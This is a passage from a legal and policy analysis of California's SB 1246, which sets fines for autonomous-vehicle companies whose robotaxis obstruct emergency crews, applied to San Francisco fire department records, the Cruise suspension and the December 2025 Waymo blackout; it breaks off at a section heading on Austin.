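| Answer officials within 30 seconds, keep enough network capacity and remote staff, and give police and firefighters override access and training (section 38751) | The DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or approve a larger operating domain, unless the company certifies full compliance |
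| Direct vehicles away from an emergency, and confirm receipt of the official's message, within two minutes (section 38751) | No certificate, but the DMV can restrict or suspend a permit |
| Use only remote drivers who are in the United States and hold a suitable license (section 38754) | No specific sanction |
| Enable remote staff to release, move or switch off a commercial AV that has no manual controls (section 38803) | The DMV may not permit deployment |
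| Keep records and send them to the DMV every quarter (section 38805) | No specific sanction, but the DMV can suspend a permit over misleading data |

The certificate is a weaker safeguard than it looks because deployment permits never come up for renewal. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A company that doesn't seek to expand its territory could therefore go years without signing a certificate.

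The ban on deployment in section 38803 is much stronger. It leaves the DMV no discretion and applies despite any other law. A company whose vehicle has no steering wheel and no way for remote staff to release it cannot pay a fine and keep deploying it.

In April 2026, the California DMV warned in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies whose AVs violate an emergency zone set by a geofencing message may face permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. Under its deployment rules, the department can reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle. It normally gives 30 days' written notice before a suspension but can act immediately against an imminent hazard. Any of these measures could easily cost a robotaxi company more than $10,000.

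The DMV wrote its rules before SB 1246 passed, and they fit the new sections poorly. The department may refuse a deployment application over a violation of sections 38750 to 38752. Violations of the rule on remote drivers (section 38754) or the duties on technicians and records (which begin at section 38800) are therefore not grounds for refusal by themselves. The ground for suspension that cites the statute covers only section 38750. The DMV could use its broader power to act against an unreasonable risk, but it would have to show the risk. It has until July 2028 to add the new sections to its list, and doing so would be sensible.

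Violating a duty that carries a fine can also lead to action on a company's permit if the DMV finds the company's conduct unsafe. The March version of the bill would have made three violations grounds for suspending, revoking or modifying a DMV or CPUC permit. The enacted version sets no such threshold, so a company could lose several court cases without any automatic effect on its permits.

### What the text leaves unsettled

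No court has yet interpreted section 38806, and several open points could decide a case.

**Which incidents count.** The chapter defines "emergency" as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. It does not define "emergency events", "emergency operations" or "law enforcement operations". A house fire is clearly covered. A police search for a burglar probably is too, because a law enforcement operation need not be an emergency. It is less clear whether the chapter covers an officer directing traffic at an intersection where the signals have lost power. The city could call this an emergency operation, since a power cut is sudden and affects an essential service, while the company could call it ordinary traffic control. Parking officers can request a technician, but their requests will often lead to no $10,000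 claim because much of their work is unrelated to emergencies.

**When the request happens.** The text starts the clock when an official "requests" a technician, but it does not specify whether the company must have received the request. Suppose the captain radios her dispatcher at 2:10, the dispatcher reaches the company at 2:14, and the road clears at 2:42. The delay is 32 minutes if the clock starts with the captain's call and 28 if it starts when the dispatcher reaches the company. The same problem arises when an official is on hold. Conklin mentions waits of up to 53 minutes during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. A court would have good reason to count from the attempt, since otherwise a company could delay the clock by failing to pick up the phone. But the company could argue that nobody can respond to a request before hearing it.

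For a vehicle without manual controls, section 38803 lets an official ask for either a technician or a tow operator, but only a request for a technician starts the 30-minute clock. A firefighter who tells Zoox to "send a tow truck" may not have started it, although a court could well treat the two requests as the same. Crews can avoid this dispute by always asking for a technician.

The act does not specify what evidence is needed to prove the time. The California DMV's testing regulations already require companies to report immobilizations. Each report must give the time of the incident, whether the car blocked an active emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and how many minutes passed before a human drove the car, on site or remotely. It does not have to include when an official asked for a technician. In the example, the report could show that the car stood still from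 2:00 to 2:45, but it would not show the request at 2:10, on which the claim depends.

SB 1246 will require companies to keep records of officials' requests, which may fill this gap if the DMV asks for times to the minute. But the act does not require the DMV, which receives those records, to pass them to city attorneys. Companies can also mark parts of the data they submit under the DMV's AV rules as confidential. A city's best evidence will probably be its own dispatch recordings. A request made through the car's voice link may be recorded only by the company, so a captain who also tells her dispatcher the time would give the city its own record.

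If the fire engine backs out at 2:25 and takes another street, but the robotaxi is still in the road at 2:45, the company and the city could disagree about when the interference ended. The company would argue that it interfered with the emergency for only 15 minutes after the request. The city could reply that the car was still an obstruction and the fire was still burning. The text slightly supports the city because it covers an obstruction "during" an emergency as well as interference with one. The city would have a much weaker case if the fire was out by 2:35.

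One request may not start the clock for every stalled robotaxi at a scene. The penalty applies per vehicle, but the clock starts with a request for "a" technician. If a captain facing ten stalled robotaxis simply asks the company to send someone, a court might start the clock for every car she described, or only for the car she was calling about. She would do better to say how many vehicles are stalled and where they are.

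The act does not prohibit a court from imposing both penalties for the same car. There is a good argument that it can, since one penalty is for failing to send a technician and the other is for a street that stays blocked. A company would object that it is paying twice for one delay, particularly if the car was there for more than 30 minutes because the technician was sent late. A judge who agreed could reduce the total without deciding whether the act allows both penalties, because both amounts are discretionary.

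The $10,000 provision sets a penalty per vehicle but does not specify who owes it. The rest of the chapter places its duties on the "autonomous vehicle manufacturer", a term that the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance could not find defined in the Vehicle Code. The committee presumed that lawmakers meant the existing definition of a manufacturer of autonomous technology, which is the company that builds a vehicle with the technology in it or the one that later installs the technology in someone else's vehicle. The answer is fairly clear for Waymo and Zoox, because each runs its own service. It is less clear for the service that Nuro plans with Uber and Lucid. Nuro holds the driverless testing permit and is the most likely defendant, but if Lucid installs the system at its factory, Nuro could argue that Lucid is the manufacturer.

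## San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, and the Cruise suspension

Robotaxis were getting in the way of San Francisco's fire crews four years before Newsom signed SB 1246. At 4:06 a.m. on 5 April 2022, Engine 12 was on its way to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have driven around the truck, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat stopped right beside it in the opposite lane. The engine could not move until the garbage truck's driver came running and cleared the way. This is the earliest case in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports, internal forms that run to 21 August 2023.

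### How the fire department kept count

At first the department had no special procedure for robotaxis, so officers sent reports up the chain of command on the general "Unusual Occurrence" form. The set contains only three forms from 2022. By June 2023 there were so many reports that the department introduced a separate "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" form, with boxes for the company's name, whether the crew had contacted it, and how long it took to respond.

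The count for 2023 was 39 in June, according to SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023). By 8 August it was 55, and Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site that published the forms, found that crews had written the vast majority since May. The forms describe about 65 separate incidents in 2023 up to 21 August, so firefighters' figure of more than 70 for that year is plausible.

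Some of the increase came from better reporting. In late April a senior officer wrote on one form that many incidents were probably going unreported, and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up. The companies were also putting more cars on the road. The forms therefore show that fire crews were encountering the problem more often, but not that the average robotaxi was performing worse.

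The state had no figures of its own to compare. SFCTA's *Transportation Authority holds autonomous vehicle hearing* points out that companies did not have to report interference with emergency crews. The DMV required reports only from vehicles in testing, not from those in deployment.

### What the crews reported

For a CPUC hearing on 7 August 2023, city officials sorted cases of robotaxis interfering with first responders into five kinds (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). In two of them, a stopped robotaxi blocks either a crew on the way to an emergency or a fire station. In the other three, a moving robotaxi drives into a fire scene, hits or nearly hits people or equipment, or behaves unpredictably nearby. A fine for long obstructions does little about moving cars, since a robotaxi that runs over a fire hose may be gone in seconds.

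Waymo cars blocked Station 2 on Powell Street twice in three days. On 5 June 2023, one stopped in front of the engine bay as Engine 2 was leaving to help someone with breathing trouble. The passenger got out and walked away, and a flustered Waymo employee needed more than two minutes to move the car remotely. On 7 June, another stopped in the same place for more than eight minutes, and the engine could not go to a medical call.

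In other cases the crew worked around the car. On 25 April a ladder truck was blocked by an oncoming Waymo car on Roanoke Street, which has a single lane. The officer asked the remote employee to direct the car into a driveway. The employee answered "yes, I understand", but the car didn't move, so the truck backed out and took another street. On 14 July a Cruise car stopped outside a fully occupied apartment building with flames coming from the top floor. It blocked both places where Truck 5 could have raised its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then moved to the far side of the street and worked without the ladder.

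During a windstorm on 21 March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it uphill. The transit agency had already cut the power to the wire. Cruise employees had to come and take manual control of the cars, then back them half a block downhill to release the tension.

Most of the obstructions with a recorded duration lasted between half a minute and ten minutes. The two longest lasted about 30 minutes, at a fire on Balboa Street on 26 July, and about 45 minutes, after a vehicle fire on Silver Avenue on 21 August. Nicholson and colleagues told the CPUC that city records showed unexpected stops lasting "minutes to hours", but that range covers blocked traffic in general. They could not compare it with Cruise's response times because the company had redacted them from a public federal filing.

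### What the companies disputed

The companies gave the CPUC much lower numbers at the same hearing. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise counted 177 cases between 1 January and 18 July in which staff had to retrieve a stuck car in San Francisco. It searched those records for keywords and found two involving first responders. In both, Cruise said, the responders got around the car and "were not impeded". Waymo counted 58 unexpected stops in the first half of the year. First responders were present at four, though Waymo said this did not necessarily mean they were impeded.

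The companies counted a narrower set of incidents than the fire department did, so their figures contradict the department's less than they seem to. Cruise left out any car that a remote assistant got moving again. Waymo counted only stops that someone had to resolve at the scene while the car was serving a member of the public. Under that definition, the first blockage of Station 2 would not count, since an employee moved the car remotely. Julia Friedlander of the city's transportation agency told the commissioners that the city had recently reviewed a handful of incidents with the companies, and that none fell into the categories they were reporting.

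Cruise's total of two looks low even by its own definition. Firefighters did not simply drive around the cars tangled in the trolley wire on Clay Street, and those cars alone would account for both.

Cruise's stronger argument was that its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times in the same period and had got through 98 to 99 per cent of them without help. It said remote staff had resolved all but 17 of the rest, and claimed 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting. If these numbers are right, a fire crew's chance of trouble with any one Cruise car was tiny. But a busy department encounters many cars, and Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, said that failing to reach one person was "one person too many". She accepted that robotaxis could improve safety by removing drunk and speeding drivers, but complained that the companies had for years told firefighters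 how to deal with the cars instead of asking how fire crews work.

### From the August vote to the loss of Cruise's permits

On 10 August 2023, three days after the hearing, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour. Both companies could already carry passengers at any hour without a driver, according to *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. News coverage often described the vote as permission to operate around the clock, as in an article republished by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2023). Being able to charge for every ride gave the companies more reason to put more cars on the street. On 16 August, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) asked the CPUC to suspend the approval, objecting that it set no limit on area, hours or fleet size.

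The obstructions continued on 11 August, when several robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach, a dense neighborhood of restaurants and bars. Fire crews reported 13 incidents from that day to 21 August, ten of them involving Cruise cars. The vote probably did not cause the first of these, since the cars were already on the road, but it made every new failure seem to reflect on the commission's judgment.

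The most serious allegation is that two stalled Cruise cars delayed an ambulance on the night of 14 August. A city bus had struck a pedestrian, Sammy Davis, and doctors declared him dead 20 to 30 minutes after he reached the hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*. The case drew little attention until Forbes obtained a fire department memo that blamed the Cruise cars. According to two reports from the ambulance crew, the cars stood in the two right-hand lanes of Harrison Street, while a fire engine and a police car shielded the patient on the left. Police tried and failed to take manual control of the Cruise cars, so the crew had to find an officer to move his police car before the ambulance could leave. In both reports, the crew concluded that the delay contributed to a poor outcome for the patient.

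Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had a clear way past its cars. The crew's reports are good evidence that the cars were in the way, but much weaker evidence that they caused Davis's death. He was already deeply unconscious with severe injuries. Neither report gives the length of the delay, and one describes it with the words "no matter how minimal". Two days later, a supervisor was still trying to find out how long the cars had stood there.

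That same week a Cruise car and a fire truck collided at an intersection. Cruise said its car had entered on a green light and the truck had struck it. Fortune (2023) reported on 18 August that the car's passenger went to the hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. Even with a green light, California law would have required the car to yield if the truck had its lights and siren on.

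After these incidents, the DMV and Cruise agreed to cut the company's operating fleet in half, according to SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023). The city's emergency management department began sending the companies electronic notices of active fires that specified how far away to stay. Cruise and Waymo reported improvements to their software. In October, city staff thought it was too early to judge whether these measures were working.

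On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on, dragging her 20 feet. On 23 October, Cruise (2023) told the city's transportation authority that it was proud of its safety record after more than 5 million driverless miles. Before the end of the month, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and testing, after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's passenger permit.

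Some later accounts, including a 2026 background paper by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, describe Cruise's driverless permits as "revoked". "Suspended" is more accurate, although Cruise never got the permits back. General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that its robotaxi service would not return.

### Nothing between a warning and a shutdown

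Dozens of fire department reports led Cruise to accept a voluntary cut to its fleet. Officials later suspended the company's permits because of a crash that severely injured a pedestrian and their doubts about Cruise's account of it, not because its cars had blocked fire engines.

According to the Assembly committee's paper, the DMV negotiated with Cruise in August 2023 because its only formal power under the 2018 rules was to suspend or revoke a permit, which it considered too drastic. The DMV could not have ordered Cruise to halve its fleet, but Cruise had good reason to agree, since refusing might have led the DMV to take the whole fleet off the road. Until then, the department had used its formal power against only one company, Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021.

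This left everyday obstructions unpunished. The DMV had no sanction smaller than closing down a company, and few regulators would do that because one car blocked a fire station for eight minutes. A human driver who fails to yield to a fire engine pays $490 and gets a point on their license, as Nicholson and colleagues reminded the CPUC, but there was nobody to ticket in a driverless car. In May 2023 a fire official wrote on a report about a blocked station that the department should be able to issue a citation using the information it had collected. The 2024 law and the DMV's 2026 regulations filled part of this gap, and the fines in SB 1246 are a further attempt to fill it.

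### Which incidents could have met the 30-minute test

The old reports give some idea of how often SB 1246's larger fine would be available. None clearly shows a robotaxi causing an obstruction for more than 30 minutes after a technician was requested. The table lists the closest cases and those too poorly documented to rule out.

| Incident in 2023 | Time recorded | Crew contacted the company? | 30-minute test |
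| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 July, fire on Balboa Street (Cruise) | Car stayed about 30 minutes | No | Not met on this record |
| 27 July, fire on 19th Avenue (Cruise) | Representative came in about an hour | Not recorded | Cannot tell |
| 5 August, car fire at the Legion of Honor (Waymo) | Company responded in 25 minutes | Yes | Not met |
| 14 August, injured pedestrian on Harrison Street (two Cruise cars) | None | Left blank | Very unlikely |
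| 17 August, traffic accident on Fulton Street (two Cruise cars) | Cars stayed for the whole incident | Left blank | Cannot tell |
| 21 August, vehicle fire on Silver Avenue (Cruise) | Car blocked the road about 45 minutes | No | Long enough, but no request recorded |

The Silver Avenue incident is the best candidate for a fine. The Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using, stopped near the engine, then drove off and blocked a side street about 50 feet away until a Cruise technician arrived. The officer wrote that the crew had not contacted Cruise, but also entered what looks like 30 minutes as the company's response time. Someone else may have called, or Cruise may have noticed the problem itself. Even if a request had been recorded, the crew was already mopping up when the car blocked the side street, so a city would have had to show that the car was still interfering with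 emergency work.

On 19th Avenue, a representative took an hour to arrive, but the fire engine backed around the car on the three-lane road with only a slight delay. At the Legion of Honor, firefighters got into the car, switched it to manual mode and moved it out of the way without waiting for Waymo's staff.

The biggest problem with the records is that many incidents include no request to the company. On the newer forms, officers who answered the question about contacting the company chose "no" about three times out of four. They had little reason to call in 2023, when a call gave them no legal right to a technician and crews often had a fire to fight. They would presumably ask more often under SB 1246, so the old reports may understate how many similar incidents would qualify after July 2028. However, Cruise told the CPUC that its retrievals took about 14 minutes, and Waymo gave an average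 of about ten. If those times are typical, the companies would usually have cleared the road well within the limit after a prompt request.

The city's presentation does not say how long the North Beach stoppage lasted. The forms also do not show when a company sent someone, which would determine whether the $5,000 fine for a late technician applied. On 19 June a Cruise car boxed in an engine outside the company's parking lot. Cruise technicians at the lot told the crew that they could not move the car and that someone had to come from the main campus. More than ten minutes later nobody had arrived, and the engine got out only because a ladder truck behind it backed up a couple of feet.

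## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The cases from 2022 and 2023 mostly involved one or two cars at a time. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars were driving in San Francisco when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. That was nearly a third of the local customers of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area, and many of the Waymo cars stopped in the road.

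Two filings to the CPUC give the fullest accounts of the day. Waymo (2026) answered a judge's questions on 30 January. Two weeks later, the city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency prepared with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

Waymo told the CPUC that some signals were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At 4 p.m. its press staff told the San Francisco Chronicle that the service was still running, according to a later Chronicle story that Mass Transit reprinted as *CA* (2026). An hour later, the cars' requests for remote help rose far above normal. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed them the next day, except where the power was still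 out.

Emergency services ran into problems earlier. The first fire unit reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 p.m., so the company had some warning well before 5 p.m. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told city supervisors in March that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. Both accounts could be right if the first stops had little to do with the traffic lights being out.

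### Why the cars waited

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car can do this without help, and Waymo counted more than 7,000 such crossings that Saturday. Sometimes, though, the car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. The answer usually comes quickly, but that evening so many cars sent requests at once that the remote staff fell behind, leaving cars stopped at intersections.

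The delays probably caused further delays. Waiting cars slowed traffic, and Waymo listed congestion and erratic human driving among the other reasons its cars stopped. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, staff may have to free one car before they can free the next, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, sent the CPUC a photograph of at least ten Waymo cars lined up near Broadway and Powell Street. The alliance noted that a stop sign controls that stretch of Broadway, so dark signals may not explain every queue.

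The confirmation check was Waymo's own precaution. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the outage, Waymo said it had introduced the check early in its deployment and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. The check had worked well enough in smaller outages. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance to the Chronicle, but he too thought the cars could have kept moving without the check.

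Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long its staff took to answer them. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the company also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars at a hearing before city supervisors on 2 March 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many more staff it would have needed.

### Thirty-one calls and a text from the mayor

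The city's 911 center took 3,978 calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day. Most had nothing to do with robotaxis, but between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. Those calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold.

The longest call lasted 53 minutes, and according to SFMTA, the staff member was on hold for most of it. Many accounts, including the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, less precisely describe the call as a 53-minute hold.

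At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. He sent five messages in three hours, with locations from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset. She answered the first ones with a thumbs-up emoji, and the two also spoke by phone. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that every location was clear and had been since before 7 p.m., and apologized that nobody had told him. Lurie then asked whether the cars were completely off the roads. She replied that rides had ended and that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back to base.

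Waymo had announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025). Clearing the cars from the streets took longer. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., while Waymo was telling cars to park and returning them to its depots in waves.

The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. That day, too, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

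### How many cars stopped

On 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer refused to give the CPUC the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed some figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually resumed driving autonomously, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

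The evidence therefore supports a figure of 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars, the number in the area. Some cars must have stopped more than once, but nobody has published how many different cars stopped.

Several official documents misstate how many Waymo cars stalled. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in April 2026 that the outage stalled "thousands of Waymo robotaxis", but even nine months after the blackout, Waymo had only a little over 1,200 cars in the whole San Francisco area. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, gave "approximately 1,500 Waymo vehicles", and the county transportation authority made the same mistake. The union SEIU California correctly counted stoppages rather than vehicles, citing "over 1,500 AV stoppages".

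The 1,593 stops are not a count of blocked intersections. Waymo pointed out that they include ordinary waits, such as those behind another stationary vehicle, and that some cars might have moved without the help they received. But the figure leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and the Taxi Workers Alliance reasonably argued that a much shorter stop can cause a long queue when the signals are out.

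Waymo's percentage also implies at most 63 retrievals. SFMTA rounded this up to "as many as 64", while the county authority wrote "at least 63", although 63 is the maximum. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

The city counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted multiple calls about the same incident once and left out complaints that gave no location. About a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven, Waymo cars blocked vehicles of Muni, the city's transit system, delaying one by 41 minutes. The true number is surely higher, since transit staff reported some cases by radio or phone that nobody wrote down.

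There is very little evidence on how long individual cars were stopped. Adam Wood, a retired San Francisco firefighter, told a state Senate committee that dozens were stuck at intersections for 20 minutes to almost an hour, according to Citizen Portal's *First responders say robotaxis can block emergency access* (2026). The article is an AI-generated summary of the hearing, so the figure needs checking against the video. Waymo has the exact durations but declined to give them to the supervisors.

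### Blocked crews and the 30-minute test

The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on the day of the outage, 58 per cent more than usual. Waymo cars interfered with its work in three cases, according to its dispatch records. SB 1246 did not exist yet, but the recorded times are enough to apply the test for its $10,000 penalty.

| Incident | Waymo called | Last sign of the obstruction | 30-minute limit | Test |
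| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substation fire | No call recorded | Firefighters moved the car | None | Not met on this record |
| Ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets | 5:28 p.m. | 5:55 p.m. | 5:58 p.m. | Probably met |
| Fire near Grant Avenue | 5:43 p.m. | 5:53 p.m. | 6:13 p.m. | Cannot tell |

At the substation, the car was in the way of further units due to arrive, so firefighters left their assigned work to move it. They lost time doing so, but the records contain no mention of a request for a technician.

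The ambulance is the strongest case. Dispatchers sent it out at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car blocked it. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 to ask it to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. If it spent all 40 minutes behind the car, it got past the car sometime between 5:55 and 6:08. Only the first three minutes of that range, until 5:58, fall within the limit.

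Waymo could object that the first call asked it to move the car and did not mention a technician. But by 5:55 city staff clearly expected a field team, so they had probably asked for one or been promised one. If a court counted the time from 5:55 instead of from the first call, the case would fail.

On Grant Avenue, a Waymo car fully blocked the street while another fire unit was trying to reach an active fire. The city had told AV companies to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mawakana's text suggests that the car was gone before 7 p.m., so it could have moved at any point in a window of more than an hour. A court would also have to decide whether a dispatcher on hold has made a request.

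Other cars may have met the test, but there isn't enough evidence to show it. About eight of the city's 42 reports mention emergency services. First responders moved robotaxis in at least four incidents, although Waymo knew of only two.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo had made two technical changes by the end of January. An internal alert now warns staff when the cars' requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Both changes deal with the cause of the backlog, but they would help less in an earthquake, when the cars would meet blocked roads as well as dark signals.

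At the March hearing, Waymo apologized and described additional training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It agreed with city officials that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars. It did not say when it would have more people to answer calls.

By 23 December, a California regulator was looking into the stalled cars, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). Two weeks later, a CPUC judge sent out questions. San Francisco then asked the CPUC to work with the DMV on requiring emergency plans from AV companies. Under the city's proposal, companies would have to consult the city on their plans, test them in joint exercises and update them as their fleets grew.

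Waymo opposed similar proposals from the county transportation authority. In comments reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Waymo argued that each company should write its own plan and make the final decisions about its cars during an emergency. It is reasonable for companies to set the details of their own plans, since their vehicles differ. Leaving them the decision to stop service is harder to accept, because in December the city was struggling with the cars hours before Waymo suspended rides.

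The DMV's April 2026 regulations, which allow restrictions short of suspension, carry out the 2024 law on emergency communication, so they were not simply a response to the blackout. The law's 30-second limit for answering the hotline was not yet in force in December 2025.

### What Waymo might have owed

If the same blackout happened after July 2028, Waymo would probably have to warn the city of a fleetwide failure. The power cut alone would not trigger this duty, but Waymo's own account suggests a shared cause. Its cars ran the same software and sent questions to the same remote staff, who could not keep up. The city would still have to show that this immobilized, or was likely to immobilize, a "substantial number" of cars. To do so, it would need to know how many were stuck at once.

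Under SB 1246, the duty to warn the city probably would have begun by 5 p.m., when the requests piled up. But the mayor was still asking about the fleet after 8 p.m. Failing to warn the city could bring a fine of up to $5,000.

The rules in section 38751 on network capacity and remote staffing most closely address the cause of the stoppages, but they carry no fine. On 20 December, Waymo seems to have been short of remote staff rather than network capacity. It did not blame the mobile network, so the exception for telecommunications failures would not help it.

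If Waymo had sent a technician late to each of 63 retrieved cars, the delays could add a maximum of $315,000 in fines. A literal reading of the dispatch duty could cover all 1,593 stops and raise that maximum to almost $8 million, but a court is unlikely to adopt that reading.

The larger penalty depends on how many cars met the 30-minute test. The totals below are hypothetical maximums, and reasonably good evidence supports only the first.

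| Hypothetical number of qualifying cars | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 1: the car that stopped the ambulance | $10,000 |
| 2: that car and the one on Grant Avenue | $20,000 |
| 8: one for each report that mentions emergency services | $80,000 |
| 63: every retrieved car | $630,000 |
| 100: a larger failure | $1 million |

The last row shows how the penalty grows with the size of a failure. Nothing in the records suggests that 100 cars met the test in December 2025. Even the row for 63 cars counts each one as blocking emergency work, although some were not blocking anything.

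### Whose fault the delay was

Before imposing either fine, a judge could consider causes beyond Waymo's reasonable control. Waymo did not start the substation fire, and the outage was serious enough for the city to advise people to stay home. Gridlock may have slowed its technicians, and its own facilities had lost power. These facts would help Waymo most if a car's technician left promptly but got stuck in traffic.

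They are a weaker excuse for the backlog. Waymo decided when its cars should ask for confirmation, how many people would answer and how many cars to keep on the road. It also knew from smaller outages that dark traffic signals led to these requests. The hotline had failed six months earlier, when there was no blackout.

Waymo made the two technical changes within six weeks, which suggests that it could have made them before the outage. California's rules of evidence generally bar a city from using later repairs to prove fault, but the city's lawyers might be able to use them to show that a fix was feasible.

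Waymo's best argument is that, by its account, remote staff were coping until about 5 p.m. and it suspended rides within an hour of their falling behind. Stopping earlier would have left people without rides on a day when other transport was also disrupted. The city could answer that firefighters had begun moving a Waymo car out of their way at 2:20 p.m., and that a company with a working hotline would have known its cars were causing trouble. In its filing, Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge", an argument that will be harder to make for a company that has the same failure after July 2028.

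## Single robotaxis at emergency scenes in 2025 and 2026

First responders sometimes drive a stuck Waymo car away themselves, even on ordinary days, when the company's remote staff do not face hundreds of requests at once and a single car should be easier to clear. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six emergencies in which first responders took control of a Waymo car and moved it out of traffic, although the company has its own roadside assistance team.

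### A grass fire on Interstate 280

Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, south of San Francisco. The fire spread uphill to a college and jumped the freeway, which closed in both directions, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers led stranded southbound drivers the wrong way along the freeway to the nearest exit.

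A Waymo car with one passenger in the back seat was among the stranded vehicles. It first tried to keep driving south. Isaiah Narciso, a driver who filmed it, said it pulled onto the shoulder, apparently to pass the queue, then had to reverse because the cars in front were turning around on the CHP's instructions.

Waymo's remote staff could not get the car out. TechCrunch reported that one of them called 911 and asked officers at the scene to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. The CHP said an officer called Waymo, which authorized him to drive the car. Both calls may well have happened. The officer drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and left it at a park-and-ride lot, and Waymo later arranged a private tow.

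The officer needed about 30 minutes to access and move the car, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office. The release doesn't give a source for the figure or specify when the 30 minutes began, and the Almanac's report gives no duration. Neither account mentions a fire engine stuck behind the car, so the known harm to the emergency response is the lost time of an officer who was needed to clear a burning stretch of freeway.

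Waymo told The Almanac that it did not offer rides in that area, but did not say whether the passenger was an employee. That could matter under SB 1246, because the $10,000 penalty covers only commercial vehicles. If the car belonged to Waymo's ordinary fleet, a city could argue that the company maintained it for paid rides, even if the passenger that afternoon was an employee.

On the available record, the incident does not meet SB 1246's test, even though Cortese's office used it to argue for the bill. Nobody is known to have asked for a technician, so the 30-minute period may never have started. Waymo asked the authorities for help, whereas the bill expects the authorities to ask the company. The reported "approximately 30 minutes" also may not have exceeded 30.

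The $5,000 penalty fits better. Section 38801 would have required Waymo to send a technician as soon as it learned that the car needed someone on site, and calling 911 would not have satisfied that duty. Waymo would have had a defense if its own team had set out at the same time and could not get through the closure, but published accounts do not show when it sent anyone.

### An ambulance in Austin

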